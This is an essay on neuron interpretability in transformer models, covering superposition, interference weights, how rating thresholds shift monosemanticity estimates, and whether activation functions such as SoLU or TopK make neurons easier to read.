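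Combinations of clean neurons could meet part of this objection. There are about 166 million ways to choose three neurons out of 1,000, so a model can distinguish far more things than it has neurons. The Dallas circuit works somewhat like this. Its neurons for Texas and for capitals together lead to "Austin", and they are also useful in many other questions. But a person's date of birth doesn't follow from any combination of general concepts. If a model stores more such facts than it has neurons, it is less clear how it could do so without using the same neurons for unrelated facts.

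In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her claim is about well-trained models with little spare capacity, since a model with plenty doesn't need to compress anything. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 Small, for example, about 37,000 neurons read from and write to a stream of only 768 dimensions.

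Her remaining reason is that a method called VPD, which splits a model's weights into separate parts, found fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there were neurons. That count would be too low if VPD missed rare or weak parts.

If Linsefors is right, neurons could be clean while the connections between them remain hard to read. Suppose one neuron writes to the direction (1, 0) in the residual stream and a later one reads from (0.6, 0.8). The later neuron picks up 60% of what the first one writes, even if that link was never useful during training. The link is harmless if the two neurons never matter on the same text, but a researcher reading the weights will still see a strong connection. Turner and colleagues call connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour interference weights, and point out that even a perfect set of features would have them. Tracing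 a circuit on a particular text avoids much of the problem, because neurons that are inactive on that text contribute nothing.

### How definitions move the count

Cammarata warns against treating his 90% figure as precise, because it varies with the cut-off for weak activations and with what counts as one thing. One of his examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also fires, more weakly, on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose such a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens. The strongest 100 are about the *Titanic*, the next 300 about other voyages and steam engines, and the weakest 600 have no clear theme.

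| Firings examined | Fit "the *Titanic*" | Fit "voyages and steam engines, including the *Titanic*" |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest 400 | 25% | 100% |
| All 1,000 | 10% | 40% |

The raters for SoLU required one theme to cover 80% of the examples. By that rule, this neuron passes in three of the six cells and fails in the other three, even though the neuron is the same in all six.

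How researchers set the cut-off also matters. Some examine a fixed percentile of activations, and others take everything above a fraction of the neuron's maximum. If a neuron fires strongly on one token in 10,000, the top 3% contains 299 other tokens for each strong firing, so the neuron will appear to have no single meaning. The same 3% would contain only strong firings for a neuron that is active on a tenth of all text. A cut-off at half the maximum would treat the two neurons more alike.

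Treating two related jobs as one meaning also raises the count, from Cammarata's 90% to 97%. In small samples that he examined more closely, he also estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations. If related offshoots disqualified a neuron, the 90% would fall, perhaps by a lot. He cares less about the exact number than about why things share a neuron, which is reasonable for choosing a research strategy. But the number matters when comparing two activation functions, and the same rule must apply to both models.

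Some percentages apply only to neurons that have already passed another test. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), for example, first selects neurons whose weights align closely with one cluster of inputs (a score of at least 0.9). It then counts a neuron as monosemantic if its score for activating mainly on that cluster is above 0.5. The resulting percentage therefore covers only these specialised neurons, and a neuron could count as monosemantic even if a good part of its activation falls on other inputs.

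The choice of texts can raise or lower the count. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and lists kinds of text on which Goodfire's findings might fail. These include patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, rare tokens that provoke odd behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They are also the texts on which people would most like to understand a model. A neuron that has one meaning on ordinary web pages could have other meanings on these texts, just as the BERT unit that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied seemed to change meaning between collections of text.

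### What high counts mean for changing the activation function

When Elhage and colleagues designed SoLU in 2022, only about 35% of the neurons in ordinary models passed a one- or two-minute inspection. The 90% estimate covers poles of gated neurons in a newer model and relies on better tools and longer study, so we can't conclude from the two figures that neurons have become easier to interpret. But the figures suggest that many neurons that failed in 2022 could have been understood with more time. If so, SoLU's 25-point gain mostly reflects how quickly a person could interpret a neuron, which matters less now that agents can do the interpreting.

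Newer architectures may also have unintentionally made neurons easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may let a model hold more features while staying sparse, and note that mixture-of-experts layers enforce sparsity directly. The changes that made InceptionV1's last layer easier to interpret were likewise made for a different purpose. No study has separated the effect of the activation function from the effects of these other changes.

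A different activation function could still help most with weak activations, because the high counts provide the least evidence about them. A TopK layer removes weak activations from the computation. Korznikov and colleagues needed eight times as many neurons to match an ordinary model's loss, but they kept only eight neurons out of 8,192. Goodfire's model tolerated the removal of 92% of its expert activations without retraining, so a model trained to keep 8% might need far fewer extra neurons. Researchers could test this by training such a model on ordinary web text. TopK would not remove interference in the residual stream, where the neurons' activation function does not apply.
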